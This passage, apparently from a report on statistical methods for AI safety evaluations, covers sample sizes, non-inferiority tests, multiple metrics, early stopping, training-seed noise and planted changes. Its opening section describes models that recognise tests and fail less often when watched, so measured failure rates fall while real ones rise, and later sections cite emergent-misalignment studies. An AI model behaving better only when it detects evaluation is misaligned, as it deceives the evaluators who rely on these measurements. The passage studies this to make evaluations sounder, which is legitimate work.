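| Failure rate when it recognises the test | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Failure rate when it doesn't | 3% | 4% |
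| Measured failure rate | 2.5% | 1.9% |

The failure rate in real use rises by a third, while the measured rate falls by about a quarter. With about 9,400 runs per version, the evaluation would have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant improvement.

Pass rates rose sharply when Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be cautious. The request for caution may account for most of the increase, so the result doesn't show how much models change when they recognise a test on their own.

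Test recognition also undermines validation based on past updates. If older versions rarely recognised tests, their benchmark scores may have tracked real failures closely. That relationship no longer holds for a newer version that recognises tests more often, and data from the older versions cannot reveal the change.

Excluding runs in which either version recognised the test is unreliable because a model can recognise a test without saying so. It also biases the sample. If the new version recognises the most obvious test prompts, only the subtler ones remain, and an update may have a different effect on those. Replaying real conversations removes many of the clues that reveal a test, but comparing the measured change with the change in real use after release is a more direct check.

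### Proxies as early warnings

Sometimes an evaluator has only an unvalidated proxy. Alonso and colleagues accept that a surrogate may be the only reasonable choice when the real outcome is rare or far in the future. They also consider surrogates more acceptable in early research than in large, late-stage drug trials. A similar argument in AI safety is that a proxy can serve as an early warning. A rise in a benchmark failure rate can justify a closer look without proving that the model has become more dangerous.

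This defence works best when the failures are serious in themselves. If a new version writes usable instructions for a weapon, the developer has a reason to act, however weakly the benchmark correlates with real harm. When the only evidence is a small change in a rate, the value of a warning depends on how often such warnings are right.

Suppose that 10% of updates make a model more dangerous, and that a proxy gives a warning after 60% of those updates and 20% of the others (invented figures). A warning then raises the probability that an update is dangerous from 10% to 25%, and the absence of a warning lowers it to about 5%. If the proxy instead gave a warning after 20% of both kinds of update, the probability would stay at 10% with or without a warning. The two proxies give warnings at similar overall rates, 24% and 20%, so an evaluator with no data on outcomes can't tell which one is useful.

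An early warning therefore needs some validation, though less than a full replacement for the outcome. Follow-up investigations of updates that triggered a warning can provide it, as long as the evaluator also investigates a random sample of updates that didn't. Dean and colleagues use a small number of observed outcomes to correct the bias in a proxy, with the same prediction-powered inference that combines judge scores with human labels.

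The defence doesn't justify treating the absence of a warning as proof of safety. In the better of the two invented cases, one in twenty updates without a warning is still dangerous, which may be far too many if the possible harm is severe. A model that behaves better whenever it recognises a test will also set off fewer warnings. A warning would still deserve a closer look, but a clean result would be much weaker evidence of safety.

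## What does a significant difference, or the absence of one, establish?

An evaluation can measure the right outcome and still have too few runs to support a reassuring conclusion. The earlier hypothetical comparison of 10 failures with 15, in 500 runs per version, showed no significant difference, but the 95% interval for the change in failure rate runs from a fall of 0.9 percentage points to a rise of 2.9. The new version could therefore be slightly safer or could fail more than twice as often. Even if both versions had failed ten times, the interval would have extended 1.7 points on either side of zero.

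"No significant change" means only that the evaluation didn't find one. A developer who relies on that phrase also has an incentive to run the evaluation fewer times, because fewer runs make a significant result less likely.

### Showing that a failure rate has not risen

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Before collecting any data, the evaluator chooses a margin, which is the smallest unacceptable rise in the failure rate. The new version passes only if the whole 95% interval for the change lies below the margin. A small evaluation has a wide interval, so fewer runs make it harder to pass. With 500 runs per version, a true failure rate of 2% for both, and a margin of one percentage point, the new version would pass only about 20% of the time.

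The planning formula is the earlier one, except that the denominator contains the distance between the margin and the true change:

n per model = 7.85 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (margin − true change)².

The table applies it to a starting rate of 2% and a margin of one point.

| New version's true failure rate | Runs per model |
|---|---|
| 1.5% | about 1,200 |
| 2% | about 3,100 |
| 2.25% | about 5,800 |
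| 2.5% | about 13,800 |

(Example figures, for an 80% chance of passing.)

If nothing has changed, ruling out a one-point rise takes about as many items as detecting one, but the number grows quickly if the update has raised the failure rate even slightly. Pairing reduces the number needed here too. If the two versions share eight of every ten failures, they disagree on only 0.8% of items, and the paired formula gives about 630 shared items. That figure is rough, because the versions would disagree on only about five of them.

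The comparison should also use a fixed reference version. Otherwise, five updates could each pass the test but together add nearly five points.

An equivalence test can rule out changes larger than a chosen margin in either direction. It suits changes that should not affect behaviour, such as a cheaper way of running the same model. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) applies one to speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one checks it. With a margin of three percentage points either way, 25 of 27 comparisons passed. The other two, both on tests of ability, failed even though the measured difference was zero, because the scores were at the ceiling, where intervals based on the normal approximation are unreliable. A three-point margin might suit a failure rate of 30%, but it would allow a rate of 2% to rise to almost 5%.

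Equivalence claims often lack a margin. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed model (one stored with less numerical precision so that it takes fewer resources to run) performs as well as the original. None stated a margin in advance, and five came with too little information to assess numerically.

Singh also publishes tables of how many items an equivalence test needs, based on how often compressed models disagree with their originals. They list 2,164 items for a margin of two points on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. But the formula accounts for missing only one of the test's two limits, and a model with no real change can miss either by chance. These sample sizes therefore give about 60% power, not the stated 80%. Reaching 80% takes about 39% more items, or roughly 3,000 for MMLU.

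### Significant but small, and equal but different

Whether a difference is significant and whether its interval lies within the margin are separate questions, so a result can fall into any of four groups. The table illustrates them with invented intervals and a margin of one point.

| 95% interval for the change, in points | Significant? | Does it rule out a one-point rise? |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 to +0.6 | No | Yes |
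| +0.1 to +0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| −0.9 to +2.9 | No | No |
| +0.3 to +1.9 | Yes | No |

The results of *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, are like those in the second row. Four models scored significantly differently in the two languages, but by at most 4.8 points, which is within the chosen margin of 10. With enough data, almost any real change becomes significant. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) makes this point about tests of whether two models are identical, since every useful update changes the model.

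Equivalent average scores also don't show that two models perform the same on each item, because improvements on some items can cancel failures on others. In one of Singh's experiments, two methods of compressing the same model scored 0.58 points apart on 1,000 mathematics problems, yet 9.1% of the answers were right only under the first method and 8.5% only under the second. Singh also compared published results for 1,707 pairs of original and compressed models. The total scores were identical in 145 pairs, but in 128 of those the two models got different items right.

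*Where Did the Update Go?* describes a medical update that silently changes a tenth of a model's legal answers. A test of average accuracy would not detect this if the new answers were no less accurate overall. In a safety evaluation, a patch could similarly protect a model against one kind of attack and expose it to another without changing the overall failure rate. An evaluator who cares about each category has to set a separate margin for each.

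### A null result from a biology trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an important null result for AI safety. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether they completed a core sequence of three tasks.

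Four of the 77 people with language models completed the task (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%; p = 0.76). The ratio of the two completion rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the completion rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

The trial was too small because the tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them. With about 76 people per group and a true rate of 6% without models, the trial would have had an 80% chance of finding a significant difference only if the rate with models had reached about 21% for a two-sided test, or about 19% for the one-sided test the trial used. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success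 and 73% power to detect a tripling.

A non-inferiority version of the trial would have needed more people. Ruling out a rise from 6% to 12% takes about 250 people per group, even if the models have no effect.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues recovered some information by pooling all five tasks in a hierarchical Bayesian model. They estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any benefit. For the core sequence, the same analysis gave a ratio of 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35).

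These estimates make a very large average benefit unlikely, but they are compatible with both no benefit and a doubling. They also depend on an analysis chosen after the main result and on the assumption that the tasks are similar enough to pool. A policymaker could reasonably conclude that models from mid-2025 didn't turn most novices into competent virologists. However, the trial doesn't rule out meaningful help from those models, and it provides even less evidence about later ones.

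Graded outcomes were more informative than the pass rate. For 21 of 22 intermediate steps, people with language models were more likely to reach the step than people without them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones. A statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps gives a probability of benefit between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

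### Testing many metrics

The trial's most favourable result for a single task was in cell culture, where 68.8% of people with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). But Hong and colleagues tested four individual tasks in two groups of participants, and the more results an analysis includes, the more likely one is to look significant by chance.

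If a new model version is no different from the old one, testing 20 independent metrics at the 5% level has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of producing at least one false alarm. The chance is lower if the metrics tend to move together, because their false alarms overlap.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 metrics, the threshold becomes 0.25%, and the 7.85 in the planning formula becomes 14.9. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% then takes about 7,300 runs per model on each metric instead of 3,800. If the evaluator still uses 3,800 runs, power falls from 80% to about 41%.

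Vadnere and Lonarkar (2026), in *Memory Canonicalization*, rewrote an AI assistant's stored memories to make different models interpret them more consistently. One of six comparisons showed an improvement, but its p-value of 0.010 was just above the Bonferroni-corrected threshold of 0.0083, so they report the result as exploratory.

In a safety evaluation, missing a real regression can do more harm than investigating a false alarm. The evaluator can keep the usual 5% threshold as a screen and retest only the flagged metrics on fresh runs. If none of 20 metrics has changed, the screen will flag about one on average, and the chance that any of the 20 is flagged again in the same direction is about 2.5%. With 3,800 runs in the first round and 7,600 in the second, a real rise from 2% to 3% is flagged in both rounds 78% of the time. When nothing has changed, retesting adds about 10% to the total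 number of runs, while a Bonferroni correction nearly doubles it.

Testing many metrics causes a different problem in non-inferiority tests. If the new version must pass on all 20 metrics, extra metrics don't make it easier for an unsafe version to pass, so the threshold needs no correction. But an unchanged version with an 80% chance of passing each independent test has only about a 1% chance of passing them all. Raising its chance of passing all 20 to 80% takes about 7,100 runs per model on each metric, instead of 3,100.

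All these corrections assume that the evaluator counts every test, including abandoned ones. A researcher who tries several judges, prompts and cut-offs and reports the best combination has run many tests. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers fix their analysis in advance and run it on the next model to be released, which they can't have tried beforehand. A safety team could fix its metrics and margins before it gets access to the new version.

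### Stopping when the result looks clear

Checking the results as they arrive also raises the chance of a false alarm. When there is no real difference, an evaluator who tests for significance at the 5% level after each fifth of the planned runs, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 14% chance of a false alarm. With ten checks the chance is about 19%, and with unlimited checks a false alarm is eventually certain.

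Medical trials have long used stricter thresholds for interim checks. The O'Brien–Fleming rule requires very strong evidence at early checks and nearly the ordinary level at the last. With five checks, it raises the maximum number of runs by only about 3%, so detecting a rise from 2% to 3% would take at most about 3,900 runs per model. If the regression were large, the evaluation could stop much sooner.

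Confidence sequences remove the need to plan the number of checks in advance. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an ordinary 95% interval keeps its guarantee only at a sample size fixed in advance, while a confidence sequence is a series of intervals that has a 95% probability of containing the true value in every interval. The evaluator can therefore check the results after every run and stop for any reason. *CELEUS* (2026) combines the same kind of guarantee with methods that choose which items to test and use cheaper models to predict the results. But in one common version of confidence sequences, the intervals are at least 55% wider than ordinary ones, and matching the ordinary width takes about 2.4 times as many runs.

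*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute that stops an evaluation when the estimate is precise enough, whatever its value. By default, it stops when a 97% Bayesian interval is less than five points wide. In nine test cases, each with about 200 items and ten runs per item, it would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the runs. The scores differed from those of the full evaluations by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most.

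These savings apply to rough measurements of a score. At a failure rate of 2%, an ordinary interval becomes that narrow after about 150 independent runs, but the minimum detectable rise with that many runs is still more than seven points. An evaluator looking for a one-point change would need a much stricter setting and would save much less.

When failures are rare, a test may begin with none by chance, which makes the estimate look more precise than it is. Pilditch's software compensates by treating intervals as five times wider when the estimated rate is below 1%. None of the nine cases had a rate that low, but Pilditch tested the safeguard separately.

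### Did the training change cause the difference?

Even a sound demonstration that a patched model fails less often than the old one applies only to those two models. It doesn't establish that the patching method makes models safer, because retraining the old model with a different seed might also have lowered the failure rate.

If the true failure rates of models trained with the same recipe have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points (an invented figure), the difference between two models from different recipes has a standard deviation of 0.7 points from the seeds alone. With one model per recipe, the smallest reliably detectable effect is 2.80 × 0.7, or about 2 points, even with unlimited evaluation runs. Detecting a one-point effect takes five or six models per recipe, and a half-point effect takes about 17. These model counts allow for estimating the standard deviation from the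 same few models.

Measurements of the real scatter are recent and come mostly from small models. In the 150-model study by Chang and colleagues, estimating a recipe's average jailbreak success rate from a single model gave a standard error of 3.44 points, while the averages of the 25 recipes had a standard deviation of only 3.5 points. Comparing one model from each of two recipes put the recipes in the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged by the averages of all six models per recipe. By the formula above, two recipes would have to differ by almost 14 points to be told apart reliably with one model each. Using three initial training runs per recipe lowers the standard error to 1.99 points and the detectable difference to about 8.

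Starting two safety-training methods from the same base model can remove part of this noise from a comparison between them. The base model accounts for roughly 60% of the seed-related variance in those experiments, and that variance cancels to the extent that the base model affects both methods equally.

Seeds matter in later training as well. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on harmless data, with five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They counted how many of 440 harmful requests each model fulfilled. The largest gap between seeds, among many settings, was between 73% and 82%, and part of that gap is noise from sampling the replies. Fine-tuning clearly raised harmfulness in every case, so seed noise is a much bigger problem for claims about small differences than for claims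 about large ones.

*Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for each of several ways of training Qwen3-8B to refuse requests. The rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests differed by up to 2.3 points between seeds, and the rate of refusing harmless requests differed by up to 8.0 points. These are also the largest differences among many comparisons, and two seeds give only a rough estimate of the typical variation.

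Many experiments still train one model per condition. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures emergent misalignment in 104 combinations of model and training data, with one seed each, and acknowledges that its intervals do not include variation between training runs.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, separately, on secure code as a control. They used two seeds and compared the two resulting versions of each model on 240 prompts. The control matters because any fine-tuning can weaken safety training. If they had compared the insecure-code models only with the originals, they would have attributed all of that damage to the insecure code.

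In two of the 12 models, insecure code made behaviour significantly worse with both seeds, and in three others with only one. Schreiber and Goldstein call the effect inconsistent in those three, but a real effect with an 80% chance of reaching significance with each seed would do so with exactly one of two seeds 32% of the time. For Llama 3.1 70B, the average score fell by 0.99 points out of 10 with one seed and by a significant 2.06 with the other. Because the score fell with both seeds, these results don't show that the effect was present with one and absent with the other. Averaging the results across seeds and giving an interval for the recipe's effect would be more informative than counting significant results, although with two seeds that interval would be very wide.

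### Planting changes of known size

Power calculations depend on assumptions about the judge, the items and the noise. An evaluator can test these assumptions together by creating a change of known size and checking whether the evaluation detects it.

Researchers already use a simple form of this check. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports on methods for reducing misalignment. Before testing them, the researchers ran their evaluation on a published model known to be misaligned. They would have stopped if its measured misalignment rate had been below 15%, because the evaluation could not have shown a strong reduction. The misaligned model scored 24%, and an untouched model scored 0% in 400 replies. The evaluation can therefore detect a difference of 24 percentage points, but these results don't establish whether it can detect a difference of one point.

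Smaller changes can come from mixing outputs. If the old version fails 2% of the time and the misaligned model 24%, replacing 4.5% of the old version's outputs with the misaligned model's raises the failure rate to 3%. The evaluator can then:

1. draw an artificial "new version" from the mixture and another sample from the old version;
2. put both through the judge and the planned significance test;
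3. repeat this 100 times and count how often the test finds a rise;
4. do the same for planted changes of half a point, two points and no change at all.

The share of planted changes detected at each size estimates the evaluation's real power. A detection rate of 80% would have a standard error of 4 percentage points after 100 repetitions. With no planted change, about 5% of comparisons should be significant, and a much higher share means that the error bars are too narrow.

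*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* uses resampling in a similar way. In one of its tasks, a model judges which of two days' meals contain fewer calories. The researchers resampled 100 items so that the second day was the right answer in 55% to 95% of them, instead of half, and checked which effects the models detected. Because the confidence intervals overlap, they conclude that repeating a measurement on the next model loses no detectable power compared with repeating it on the same model. But overlapping intervals don't rule out a loss, which would take an equivalence test with a stated margin.

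Mixing outputs tests the judge and the statistics, but not whether the prompts would draw out a new kind of failure. To test that, the evaluator has to train a model to misbehave at a target rate and run the whole evaluation on it. This takes far more work, and the model's true rate of misbehaviour can only be estimated. Planted failures may also be cruder than natural ones and easier for a judge to recognise. If so, the detection rate is an upper limit on the rate for subtler changes.

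### What a system card needs to report

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 says the model's lower election-integrity results are within the margin of error, but how much that rules out depends on the size of the test. If each version had answered 1,000 separate prompts with a failure rate of about 2% (invented figures), any measured rise in that rate of up to 1.2 points would be within the margin of error. A measured rise of 1.2 points would be compatible with a true rise of about 2.5 points.

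Singh proposes that anyone who claims equivalence should state a margin, run the paired test, report how many items changed in each direction, compare the sample size with the required size, and release the result for every item. Releasing harmful prompts and replies could help attackers, but a developer can publish the labels without the text. For safety comparisons, the developer should also say how many metrics it examined, whether the same judge graded both versions, and whether the claim is about these two models or a training method.

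An informative entry can report most of this in a few lines. For the example at the start of this section, it could read: "The model failed in 15 of 500 runs, compared with 10 of 500 for the previous version. The observed failure rate rose by 1.0 percentage point (95% interval −0.9 to +2.9), so these results do not rule out a doubling."
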